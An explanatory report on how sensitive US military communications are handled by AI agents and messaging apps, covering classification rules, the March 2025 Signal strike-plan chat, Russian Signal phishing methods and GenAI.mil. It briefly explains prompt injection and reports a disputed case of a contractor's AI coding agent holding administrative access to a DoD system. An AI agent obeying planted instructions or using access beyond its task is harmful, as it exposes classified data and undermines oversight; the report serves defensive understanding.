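# Security of sensitive military communications handled by AI agents and messaging apps

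## What counts as sensitive military communication, and what does an AI agent do with it?

Sensitive military communication is any message, file or conversation about defence work that the people handling it may not share freely. It ranges from the targets of a coming air strike to a draft budget briefing. Most of the public evidence on how such information leaks comes from the United States. Its Department of Defense (DoD), which the current administration calls the Department of War, grades this information and gives each grade its own networks and handling rules. Officials wrote most of those rules for paper, email and government-run networks.

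Military staff and contractors now also use AI agents and commercial messaging apps such as Signal. An AI agent is software in which a language model, a program that produces text, chooses and carries out steps such as reading mail or sending a reply. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the DoD's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, supported the deployment of hundreds of thousands of agents within five months of its launch in December 2025.

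### The grades of sensitivity

The classification system is based on Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009), which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009. Only designated officials may classify information for the first time, and only if they can identify or describe the damage that its release would do. The expected damage determines which of three levels applies. Two broader groups, controlled unclassified information (CUI) and nonpublic information, fall below the classified levels.

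| Label | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Release could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security | How an intelligence agency reads a foreign army's coded radio traffic |
| Secret | Release could cause "serious damage" | The time and targets of an air strike that has not yet happened |
| Confidential | Release could cause damage | How many of a squadron's aircraft cannot fly this week |
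| CUI | A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits controls | Source code written for a military drone's control station |
| Nonpublic | The DoD has not cleared it for release | A draft briefing or a programme's schedule |

The three classified examples are illustrations. In practice, staff look up a fact's level in a classification guide that an authorised official has approved for that subject.

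According to the National Archives' *CUI Glossary*, information counts as controlled unclassified information (CUI) only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or specifically permits its protection. This does not depend on an official's estimate of damage. For example, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction on how the DoD builds and manages programs, treats source code and design documents with a specific military use as CUI.

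Nonpublic information is the broadest category. It covers everything the DoD has not cleared for release, including CUI, according to the Department of Defense's *Security of Non-DoD Information Systems Processing Unclassified Nonpublic DoD Information* (2019). A contractor's computers must meet 15 basic safeguards to hold nonpublic information, and a much longer federal standard if they hold CUI.

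Executive Order 13526 sets three conditions for access to classified information: a favourable decision on the person's eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. Need to know means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires the specific information for an authorised government task. A clearance therefore does not give someone access to everything classified at that level. For example, an analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies Pacific shipping has no need to know the names of informants in Africa.

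Compartments narrow access further. Intelligence agencies use them to protect sources and methods, which they call sensitive compartmented information, and the military uses similar special access programmes. A few cabinet-level officials may create such a programme, normally after finding that the information faces an exceptional threat and that the usual access criteria for its classification level would not protect it. A radar-evading coating for a new bomber might qualify, in which case an engineer with a Top Secret clearance would learn nothing about it until she was admitted to the programme.

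All these restrictions apply to the information itself, so they still apply when it is copied. Anyone who summarises a Secret document must carry its markings into the summary. A classified fact typed into a chat without a marking is still classified, and a leak does not automatically declassify it. The National Archives similarly defines CUI "re-use" to include paraphrase, and "document" to include drafts, summaries, copies and the metadata attached to them.

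Labels are less reliable than this scheme implies. In October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg criticized outdated procedures in a memo for producing incorrect classifications, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Two months earlier, an Air Force notice had described high error rates and frequent overclassification among the hundreds of officials who make the original classification decisions. Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools to help. In the meantime, people and programs that rely on page markings will sometimes be misled by incorrect ones.

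### How harmless facts add up

Suppose a fighter squadron is about to move overseas, and the date and destination are Secret. A fuel order names an airfield, a hotel near that airfield receives a booking for 200 people, and a notice on the squadron's unclassified network cancels leave from the ninth of the month. None of these documents is classified, but someone who reads all three can tell roughly where the squadron is going and when.

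Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and that meets the normal standard for classification. The provision is hard to apply in daily work. A clerk who orders fuel for a squadron has nothing to mark if the order is unclassified on its own, and perhaps nobody in the squadron ever sees it together with the other documents that would make the compilation classified.

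*CUI 101* (2022), a presentation from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at defence contractors, calls controlled unclassified information (CUI) "the path of least resistance for adversaries" because fewer controls protect it. It also suggests that the loss of CUI in aggregate can be the most significant risk to national security. That is the agency's judgement rather than a measurement, and the agency has some reason to stress the value of information it is responsible for protecting. But it is not disputed that facts that look unclassified individually can reveal something classified when an adversary considers them together. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, made this point about network details in IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*.

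### Three networks, and the cloud

The DoD separates the grades mainly by using separate computer networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified work, including CUI. It connects to the public internet through controlled access points, according to an archived page from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's technology (DISA's *SBU IP*). SIPRNet carries information up to Secret. JWICS carries Top Secret and compartmented material, and links military bases with intelligence sites around the world. All three offer ordinary services such as email, so an officer may have a separate account on each.

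IBTimes UK described SIPRNet and JWICS as air-gapped, meaning isolated from outside networks. This makes it hard for outsiders to get in but does little to stop insiders from leaking. Most of the publicly known leaks from JWICS came from people who had legitimate access at the time. The need-to-know rule is meant to limit what any one person with access can take.

Much of this work now runs on commercial cloud services, which the DoD grades by impact level (IL). IL2 is for public and other low-sensitivity data. IL4 and IL5 are for CUI, with IL5 for the more sensitive kinds. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that IL6 is for information up to Secret. In May 2026, the DoD announced agreements with technology companies to bring AI to its classified networks, and these agreements also mention an IL7. Oracle, one of those companies, lists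 its clouds as covering levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and names its Top Secret and special access environments separately, according to Edwards. So IL7 seems to be a working name for clouds above Secret.

A system needs an authorisation to operate, as well as a grade, before it may go into service. This authorisation is a designated senior official's formal decision to accept the risk of running that system with a particular set of security controls. Cloud software usually goes through two stages. DISA first examines the supplier's service and grants it a provisional authorisation. An official in the organisation that wants to use the service then judges the risk of that use, issues the authorisation to operate and keeps it up to date.

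A system's authorisation sets the grade of data it may hold, but does not determine whether a given message belongs there. A user can paste a Secret paragraph into an authorised IL5 service, which is not approved to hold Secret data. A user can also send a permitted document, on a permitted system, to a colleague who has no need to know its contents.

### What end-to-end encryption protects

Commercial messaging apps are outside this system of networks and grades. Their claim to security rests largely on end-to-end encryption, which strongly protects messages in transit. The sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipients' devices hold the keys to unscramble it. The company's servers relay the message, but neither the company nor anyone who taps the connection can read it.

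Encryption protects a message only until it reaches the endpoint, the device or program where it becomes readable again. An attacker who has planted spyware on a phone sees what the phone's owner sees. In *Encrypted messaging for military operations poses critical risks, UB experts say* (Richter, 2025), Kevin Cleary, who teaches management science at the University at Buffalo, expected hostile states to target officials' personal phones for this reason.

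The choice of recipients is a separate weakness, because encryption does not protect a message from anyone added to a group by mistake. In March 2025, a journalist added by mistake to a Signal group received senior US officials' plans for an air strike. Cleary pointed to the lack of any second check on who joins. An outsider would have had no account to add on a classified network.

Using a messaging app can also leave an organisation without a record. An official mail system keeps copies that the organisation controls and that investigators or archivists can search later. In a messaging app, the only readable copies may be on the participants' phones, where a timer can delete them. US law requires officials to preserve records of government business, and encrypting messages does not fulfil that duty.

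When a user connects an AI agent to a messaging account to summarise the day's conversations, the agent becomes another endpoint and receives the decrypted text, just as the user does. If the agent's software then sends that text elsewhere, the app's encryption no longer protects it.

### One task, step by step

For example, a supplier emails a logistics captain in the squadron that is about to move, asking when and where to deliver spare engine parts. The captain types an instruction asking her agent to find the supplier's question and draft an answer.

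The agent has two main parts. The language model usually runs on a large server in a data centre. The surrounding software connects the model to the captain's mail and files, and may run on her computer or in the cloud. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the software to perform a named action.

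The software first sends the model the captain's instruction, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call to search the inbox for the supplier's name. The software runs the search with the captain's credentials, finds three emails and adds their text to the context, which is all the text the model receives to produce its next output. The emails, which were originally only on the mail server, are now also in the working memory of the agent's software and in the context on the model's server.

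The emails do not contain the delivery date, so the model requests a search of the squadron's shared files. Many systems prepare for such searches by splitting documents into short passages and storing them in an index, along with lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If this one does, the index held a copy of the delivery schedule before the captain asked anything. The software retrieves the passages that best match the request and adds them to the context.

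In the usual design, the model retains nothing between steps, so the software resends the whole context each time. The same three emails may travel to the model's server four or five times during one small task, and the server may keep them for a while in a cache, a temporary store that saves repeated work. The model also receives instructions and retrieved material as a single run of text. This allows prompt injection, an attack in which the agent treats words planted in an email or document as a command.

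Finally, the model writes a reply and uses a tool call to save it in the captain's drafts folder. The draft restates the date and place from the schedule in new words, so any restrictions on the schedule also apply to the draft. The agent's software normally saves the session so that the captain can return to it, and a log may record every instruction, tool call and result. If she sends the reply, her sent mail and the supplier's mailbox will each hold a copy. Backups may duplicate any of these.

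One question from a supplier has therefore left text in the mail server, the file store, the search index, the agent's memory and saved session, the model server and its cache, the drafts folder, the log and two mailboxes. Each of these may have a different administrator. Executive Order 13526 defines access to classified information as the "ability or opportunity" to gain knowledge of it, so an administrator who could open the log has access to its contents even if he never opens it.

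### Answering and acting

A simple chatbot would have done less. The captain would have found the email and looked up the schedule herself, pasted text into a window and copied the answer back into her mail. The chatbot's supplier would hold whatever she pasted, which could be serious enough. But she would have chosen each piece of text, and no email would have left her mailbox until she sent it.

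The agent chose the text for her. It works with her credentials, so it can open anything she can on the mail server and file store unless someone has set narrower limits. This is far more access than the delivery of engine parts requires. If she had asked for a summary of the week's preparations, the agent could have combined the fuel order, the hotel booking and the leave notice and written out how they were connected.

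Some security rules already cover software that acts for a user. The 2019 Department of Defense (DoD) instruction requires contractors to limit access to authorised users and "processes acting on behalf of authorized users", and to identify and authenticate both. What such a process can do depends on whose credentials it has. In a disputed case from 2026, a contractor's credentials reportedly gave a personal AI coding agent administrative access to a DoD system on NIPRNet, where it could deploy software and create cloud servers. According to IBTimes UK, the contractor's employer, Accenture, said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit.

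## What did the Signal affair show about putting military plans on a messaging app?

On 15 March 2025, US forces began a campaign of air and missile strikes against the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had attacked ships in the Red Sea. Two hours before the first strike, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth sent the timetable to a Signal group of 19 people, including a journalist.

The fullest account comes from the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the department's internal watchdog. Its investigators took sworn testimony from ten current and former officials. Hegseth gave them a written statement but declined an interview and would not let them examine his phone, so they relied partly on the transcript published by *The Atlantic*. A DoD lawyer questioned that transcript because Hegseth's phone held at least one message missing from it. Hegseth confirmed sending the timetable,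 so that part of the transcript is not in doubt.

### The message and its source

Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, created the Signal group to coordinate senior officials over the next 72 hours. Its members included Vice President JD Vance, the secretaries of state and defense, and the directors of national intelligence and the CIA. Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor-in-chief of *The Atlantic*, was also in the group, and his screenshots show a notice that Waltz had added him.

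The investigators made no finding of their own on how this happened. Waltz later took full responsibility in a Fox News interview, according to indy100's *Pete Hegseth just attacked leakers in a new Department of War video*, but also suggested that Goldberg might have deliberately tricked someone into giving him access. *The Atlantic* stood by its reporting. Dunlop (2025) reported in *Hegseth's Signal use risked harm to US forces, watchdog says* that President Trump largely blamed Waltz and eventually replaced him.

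The timetable came from a classified email. At 8:54 p.m. on 14 March, the general in charge of US Central Command, which ran the operation, sent the strike plan over SIPRNet to Hegseth's office and other senior officials. Banners at the top and bottom of the email marked it SECRET//NOFORN, meaning Secret and not for release to foreign nationals. The email lacked the paragraph markings that DoD rules also require, so everything in it counted as Secret.

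Hegseth followed the operation the next day from a temporary secure room at his home, where he had classified lines to the commanders. At 11:44 a.m. he used his personal phone to send the Signal group a schedule. F-18 jets would take off 31 minutes later, at 12:15, and could begin striking at 1:45. Drones would drop bombs at 2:15, and a second wave of jets would strike at 3:36, when ships would also launch the first Tomahawk missiles.

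The message also included the assurance "We are currently clean on OPSEC" (operations security, the practice of keeping useful facts from an enemy). The same sentence appears in the general's email. By 12:55, when Central Command emailed an update, the strike times had changed, so the schedule in the chat was out of date.

### Was it classified?

The White House and the DoD denied that Hegseth had leaked military secrets, although officials acknowledged that senior leaders had used the chat (Robertson, 2025, *White House, DOD deny that Hegseth leaked military secrets in chat app*). Hegseth told reporters that "Nobody was texting war plans". *The Atlantic* at first withheld the operational details, but published them on 26 March after several members of the group said publicly that nothing in the chat was classified.

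Hegseth's defence rests on his legal power, as head of the department, to decide whether any DoD information needs to be classified. Only the president can overrule him. In a July 2025 statement, he wrote that he had taken "non-specific general details" from the email and determined that they were either unclassified or safe to declassify. He called the claim that the messages contained classified information "false as a matter of law".

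The DoD Office of Inspector General accepted that Hegseth had this authority. It described the message as sensitive, nonpublic information that he had determined did not require classification, and it did not find that he had disclosed classified information. Other evidence in its report fits his account less well. Central Command's classification guide puts the operational movement of aircraft at Secret. In April, a Central Command official told investigators that the information was still classified and reported knowing of no request to declassify it. DoD rules also require classified information to carry a declassification marking before anyone handles it as unclassified. The report mentions no such marking, and its only direct evidence of Hegseth's decision is the account he wrote four months later. The investigators did not try to establish whether anyone had broken criminal law.

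DoD policy bars nonpublic information from unapproved apps, whether or not it is classified. The investigators found that Hegseth violated DoD policy by using a personal phone for official business and by sending nonpublic information over Signal. They also found that he and his office failed to keep the messages as federal law requires.

According to Dunlop, Hegseth called the report a "total exoneration". The report supports him only on his authority over classification. Its findings went against him on his use of the phone and the app, and on the missing records.

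The two sides also disagree about the danger. The investigators concluded that Hegseth's message had put the mission and US pilots at risk. If the Houthis had seen it, they might have moved people and equipment away from the targets or tried to counter the attack. Hegseth replied that he had named no targets or locations, that any observer in the area could have seen the actions he described, and that the mission was a complete success. But an observer could not have seen the jets take off in advance, whereas the message gave half an hour's warning of the first take-off and two hours' warning of the first strike. The mission's success suggests that the Houthis did not get this information in time to use it, but does not show that sending it was safe.

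Officials also described other chats. One told investigators that Hegseth had posted the same attack plans in a group called "Defense Team Huddle", which included people from outside the DoD. US media had reported in April 2025 that he discussed the strikes in a second chat that included his wife and brother. The investigators could not verify the contents of any of the additional groups because they had neither the messages nor the phone.

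### What encryption could not have prevented

The March chat had at least four problems that encryption could not have prevented: the messages went to a wrong recipient, Hegseth used a personal device, the channel was unapproved, and part of the record disappeared.

Once Goldberg was in the group, his phone was a legitimate endpoint for its messages. Signal lists a group's members, but under names they choose themselves, and two members of this group appeared as "MAR" and "S M". No administrator checked the list against a staff directory. The DoD's copy of the chat, taken from Hegseth's phone, includes an automatic notice that Goldberg had left, so evidence of an outsider was visible on the Secretary's phone.

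Hegseth's use of a personal phone was a separate problem, because a phone the DoD does not manage may run software the DoD would not allow. No public evidence shows that anyone had hacked his phone, but the investigators were never able to check it.

Investigators learned that Hegseth's communications staff had, at his request, connected his phone to a monitor, keyboard and mouse at his desk in the Pentagon. Phones are banned from the Secretary's office suite, so staff kept the phone outside and ran a cable to the desk. Hegseth said that he wanted the setup for non-official messages and that it was secure and complied with the rules. Staff removed it by late April 2025, before investigators could determine whether it complied.

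DoD policy bans outside messaging services for nonpublic information "regardless of the service's perceived appearance of security", so Signal was unapproved however good its encryption was. The policy allows exceptions for critical needs when official channels are unavailable, impractical or unreliable, but the investigators found that Hegseth had several secure ways to reach the same officials from his home. Using one of them would almost certainly have kept Goldberg out, but it would not have settled whether every official in the group, including the treasury secretary, needed to know when the jets would take off.

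The app had automatically deleted some messages before staff photographed the chat on 27 March, and encryption only made them harder to recover. The DoD's lawyers argued that staff had still saved the messages within the 20 days the law allows, and that another member of the chat had set the deletion timer. The investigators were not persuaded, because the copy was incomplete.

### The wider review and its recommendations

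The investigators made no recommendation about Hegseth's own conduct because they saw it as one instance of a problem across the department. A companion report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), describes that problem and reviews seven earlier investigations. Those investigations had produced 48 recommendations, and 22 were still open in September 2025.

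In several of the earlier cases, staff used outside apps because the DoD had not given them anything suitable. At a logistics site in Romania, US Air Force personnel tracking arms deliveries to Ukraine sent official information through personal devices and messaging apps, and mishandled classified material. Their command had not given them the equipment to communicate properly or any guidance on what was classified in that mission. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some staff used unauthorised video apps and their own laptops because their organisations were unprepared for remote work.

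Other users had less excuse for using unauthorised apps. The director of the Defense Digital Service, a technology team within the DoD, regularly discussed official business on one in 2020. Four of his 11 subordinates told investigators there was a perception that people were using the app to avoid rules on records and disclosure.

The companion report made six new recommendations. In the table below, "awaiting proof" means the DoD had proposed an acceptable response but had not yet shown that it had been carried out.

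| Recommendation | DoD's reply | Status in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Provide easy-to-use, DoD-controlled messaging that works on phones, in groups and with foreign partners | Partly agreed | Awaiting proof |
| Give political appointees, generals, admirals and senior civilians their own training, with a test | Partly agreed | Awaiting proof |
| Define who may waive the ban on outside apps, and on what grounds | Agreed | Awaiting proof |
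| Cover the risks of outside apps in the annual cyber training | Refused, as redundant and not cost-effective | Disputed |
| Measure how widely staff use outside apps for official business | Partly agreed, offering a smaller risk assessment and two survey questions in about 2027 | Disputed |
| Use the results when choosing the new messaging tools | Agreed | Awaiting proof |

The first of these probably matters most, because a ban is hard to enforce on people who have no workable alternative. The DoD's technology chief conceded that existing tools did not fully meet commanders' need to exchange unclassified messages securely with coalition partners. The technology office had been working on new messaging options since the affair became public, but the department did not answer questions about them, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdog wants defense CIO to supply evidence of improvements in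 ‘Signalgate’ aftermath* (2025).

In April 2026, the public tracker of recommendations still listed two items as open with the DoD Office of Inspector General: the new tools and the office's request for a measure of how widely staff use outside apps. There is no public sign that the DoD has completed either since. A later audit of the department's mobile phone contracts, described in October 2026 in The New Republic's *Hegseth Accused of Exposing Troops’ Locations*, found that the DoD knew attackers might intercept texts to and from military phones but "had not issued policy for protecting text messages". That audit covered ordinary texts rather than apps like Signal, but it does not suggest fast progress.

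Training probably would not have prevented the March chat either. It can help people who do not know the rules, such as a new appointee who assumes that an encrypted app must be acceptable. But Hegseth defended his message as a proper use of his authority, and a DoD communications specialist was with him when he sent it.

### Phishing and linked devices

On 18 March 2025, three days after the strikes and before the public knew of the chat, DoD officials warned staff about Signal in a department-wide email. They described a "vulnerability" in the app and said that Russian hacking groups were using its linked-devices feature to spy on encrypted conversations, according to NPR's *Days after the Signal leak, the Pentagon warned* (2025). They allowed staff to use such apps for unclassified exercises in contacting and accounting for personnel, but not for nonpublic information. Signal replied that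 the warning was about phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving them access, and that it had added safeguards months earlier. NPR disclosed that its own chief executive chairs the Signal Foundation's board.

Later official warnings support Signal's description. *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), a joint notice from the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, reports that attackers had gained access to thousands of individual accounts without breaking the apps or their encryption, and describes two methods of attack.

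One attack abuses the Signal feature that lets people read their messages on a second device, such as a laptop, after they approve it from their phone. The attacker poses as one of the target's contacts and sends a link or a QR code. If the target opens the link or scans the code, they unknowingly approve the attacker's device, and Signal then sends it readable copies of new messages. The target's phone keeps working normally, so the spying can continue until the target checks the list of linked devices.

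In the other method, the attacker poses as Signal support staff and asks for the target's PIN and a verification code. With these, the attacker can take over the account and lock its owner out. The owner is likely to notice, but by then the attacker can send messages in the owner's name and try the same trick on the owner's contacts.

By June 2026 the attackers had begun to ask for Signal backup recovery keys, which open past messages, including group conversations. In *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), the FBI and CISA warned of fake support messages that persuade users to turn on Signal's backups and then hand over the key. The key remains valid even if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number, so the victim has to generate a new one, but this does not retrieve a backup that the attacker has already downloaded.

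The agencies attributed the campaign to officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and to others working for the Russian military. The targets included military personnel, current and former officials, and journalists. Dutch intelligence had warned in March that the hackers were pursuing military staff and civil servants and had probably obtained sensitive information (TechRadar, *Signal is being targeted by Russian hackers*). Victims in Germany included a former vice-president of the foreign intelligence service. *Signal Phishing Attack* (Bernhard, 2026) found digital traces that pointed to Russia and to earlier attacks in Ukraine and Moldova.

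Signal acknowledged in March 2026 that government officials were among the users whose accounts had been stolen. Its statement, quoted in Mediaite's *Secure Messaging App Warns ‘Government Officials and Journalists’ Had Accounts Stolen*, called user vigilance the best defence against phishing and promised further changes to the app's design. Vigilance is a weak defence for an organisation with thousands of potential targets, since some of them will eventually be careless.

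Staying vigilant is even harder when a message appears to come from a colleague. In a wave that began by mid-October 2026, attackers sent European journalists and politicians invitations to video conferences or chat groups that appeared to come from people they knew, according to UNN's *Hackers linked to the FSB are targeting European journalists and politicians* (2026). In at least one case, the attackers took over an acquaintance's account and used it to approach a French member of parliament.

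For a military group chat, the linked-device method may be the most troubling, because one member's mistake exposes what everyone else writes. Goldberg's name was visible in the list of members, but an attacker's laptop linked to an existing member's account adds no name to that list. Members can check only their own linked devices. The Czech cybersecurity agency advises people to do so regularly and remove any they do not recognise, according to Lupa.cz's *Hackeři jdou po uživatelích Signalu, varuje NÚKIB*.

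## Which AI systems handle military communications now, and who can reach the data in them?

The DoD has been slow to give its staff its own messaging app, but it has supplied them with AI tools quickly. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform on its unclassified network where military personnel, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million people had used the platform by September 2026. When the second Trump administration began, about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI of any kind. The DoD also wants these models on its networks for Secret and Top Secret material, but it has published much less about what is running there.

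| Model | Supplier | Data it may hold | Public status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | Google | Up to CUI (IL5) | On GenAI.mil since December 2025 |
| ChatGPT Mil | OpenAI | Up to CUI (IL5) | On GenAI.mil since 31 August 2026 |
| Grok for Government | Starshield AI | Up to CUI (IL5) | On GenAI.mil since 31 August 2026 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Classified | The first such model on classified networks; the DoD ordered its removal in early 2026 |
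| Not named | Eight companies | Secret and above (IL6 and IL7) | Agreements announced in May 2026; no public list of what is running |

### What staff may put into GenAI.mil

Some employees at first doubted that the platform was genuine. According to an official account on Joint Base San Antonio's website, posters around the Pentagon and an email from Secretary Hegseth reassured them that it was real and that he wanted everybody to start using it.

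The platform's IL5 accreditation allows staff to enter CUI but nothing classified. Some parts of the department are stricter. The Navy ordered its commands to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April 2026 but forbids them to enter personally identifiable information or protected health information, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). A Navy planner could therefore ask it to summarize a shipping plan marked CUI, but not a sailor's medical file.

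Much of the work is routine, such as memos, slides and award nominations, but some of it is closer to operations. The DoD told Congress in May that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in Latin America and the Caribbean. An operations order sets out which units will do what, where and when. Nine writers finished this one in six weeks. The department said the job normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

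The DoD's figure of 1.7 million users counts everyone who has ever used the platform. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said about half a million people use it nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a senior official's higher figure. A single week cannot have had more users than the platform's whole history, so the two officials were probably counting different things, or one of the totals was out of date.

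Use of GenAI.mil is likely to grow because leaders are pushing for it. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the DoD's research and engineering office, said that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil and that staff were under pressure to use it. He linked this to the loss of many experienced employees and to the extra work from the war with Iran (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026)).

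### How a staff member builds an agent

In spring 2026 the DoD added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff make their own agents by describing a task in ordinary language. A chatbot helps the user clarify the request, and the tool then writes the agent. The logistics captain from the earlier example might ask for an agent that reads each week's supply reports and lists the late deliveries. She could then share it with other officers.

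An official told Breaking Defense that Pentagon staff had built more than 103,000 agents within five weeks (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). Some of the most popular agents drafted standard staff papers, such as reports on lessons from an operation or estimates of what a future one would require. Others described images or analysed financial data and strategy documents.

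Later counts differ. On 1 May the DoD announced that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of agents, but two months later its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the figure was more than 100,000, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated page sponsored by Google, puts the total above half a million. Google sells the tool, so it has an interest in a high count.

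Most of these agents probably get little use. In April, staff started about 180,000 agent sessions a week, fewer than two per agent, and the official said a popular agent might account for thousands of sessions. A forgotten agent can still be a security concern if it keeps the files its maker gave it.

Public descriptions are vague about what data an agent can be given. The DoD's technology office described assistants that could take in "diverse data sources" and carry out multi-step tasks, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Designer’ Tool on GenAI.mil Platform to Expand AI Access* (2026). Breaking Defense mentioned that agents in general can reply to emails, but this does not establish that an agent on GenAI.mil can open its user's mailbox. The newer models on the platform can also keep material between sessions. ChatGPT Mil has shared files, projects and customised versions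 of the chatbot, while Grok for Government has persistent projects and reusable "playbooks" meant to preserve an organisation's knowledge, according to Executive Gov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

The DoD intends to connect more data. In June 2026 it moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, into GenAI.mil (CDAO (2026)). The office that runs the platform is also linking about 800 data sources across the department. Andrew Mapes, the office's second-in-command, told a conference in October that leaders expected every part of the DoD to share and "expose" its data. He said GenAI.mil was meant to bring models to data that people previously could not use effectively (MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026)).

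Garrett Lee, who sells security products to government for Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example of how this could go wrong. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness data and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone asks which units are most likely to struggle over the next 60 days, and the system writes an assessment of military weaknesses that none of those sources contained (MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). Lee has a commercial interest in raising such concerns. But as with the squadron's move, the assessment may be classified, and GenAI.mil is approved only for CUI.

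Specialist teams also build agents for people in the field. Captain Ryan Hetrick leads a DoD task force that works alongside units and builds on GenAI.mil, the War Data Platform (a central data hub) and Maven Smart System (an intelligence and targeting platform with more than 100,000 users). The task force worked with staff from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military to make an agent for the 2026 football World Cup. The agent prepared spot reports, which are short accounts of an event as it happens. Hetrick said it cut the time for a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. It is among the publicly described agents that come closest to handling live operational messages.

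The IL5 authorisation presumably covers the platform and its general controls, because nobody could have examined 103,000 agents individually in five weeks. Officials cite it as evidence that the agents are safe, and they expect a person to check each draft. But the authorisation cannot show that a particular captain chose the right files for her agent, or shared the agent only with people who needed those files.

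### What is running on the classified networks?

On 1 May 2026 the DoD announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers IL6 and IL7 but includes no dates or model names. An agreement with one of these companies does not necessarily mean a new chatbot on SIPRNet, because their businesses differ. OpenAI makes models, Oracle and Amazon run clouds, and NVIDIA is best known for chips.

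DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies already had authorisation to operate on classified networks or some were still seeking it, and DoD spokespeople did not respond to its questions (DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026)). In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the agreements, asked Hegseth for the full contracts, complaining that the DoD had given Congress almost no details. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released any model (Warren, 2026).

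Two later statements suggest that deployment was far from complete. Stanley said at the end of June that his office was "looking at" taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, and Mazol said in September that the DoD planned to spread the most advanced models to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes. Edwards wrote in July that GenAI.mil already hosted the companies' tools at IL6 and IL7, but this conflicts with Stanley's words in the same article and with Military Times, which described GenAI.mil in August as an IL5 platform separate from the DoD's classified AI work. The most likely explanation is confusion between GenAI.mil and the May agreements.

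Claude is the clearest case of a model that ran on these networks. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, reports that it was the first of the most advanced commercial models to do so, through a partnership with Amazon and Palantir, a data analysis company. In February 2026, as its relationship with Anthropic broke down, the DoD signed agreements with OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, to use their models in classified systems, but neither agreement shows how far deployment has gone.

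More is publicly known about the cloud services these systems run on. Amazon runs regions, or groups of data centres, for Secret material, and the DoD already uses them. On 30 June Amazon announced that cleared defence contractors could put their classified work in the same regions, each in a separate partition. Northrop Grumman was the first to do so (MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives*). The DoD and its contractors therefore increasingly depend on Amazon to keep their data separate.

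### Model suppliers, cloud operators and embedded engineers

An AI tool can involve several companies. When an analyst on a classified network used Claude, Anthropic made the model, Palantir supplied software around it, and Amazon ran the cloud. In the usual design, a server must hold the analyst's text in readable form while the model processes it. That server's administrators may be able to read what passes through it unless technical controls prevent them.

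For GenAI.mil, OpenAI has said that data stays isolated within the government's environment and that it does not use the data to train or improve its public or commercial models. This matters because a model trained on sensitive text might repeat it to other users. The promise does not specify who may open a log or a saved conversation when something breaks. Outsiders also cannot compare the promise with the contract, because neither side has published the contract in full.

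OpenAI says that under its classified arrangement, it keeps its own "safety stack", or technical safeguards against misuse, and limits deployment to the cloud, so the DoD cannot install the models on a drone or a field computer. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* states that cleared OpenAI staff will remain "in the loop". According to Executive Gov, they include engineers who work alongside the government, as well as safety researchers.

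The safeguards include classifiers, programs that check for signs that a model is being put to a forbidden use. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* explains that OpenAI will be able to run and update them to verify that the DoD respects OpenAI's limits. A classifier has to process conversations to detect misuse in them. If it flags one, someone may have to read the text to decide whether the flag was correct.

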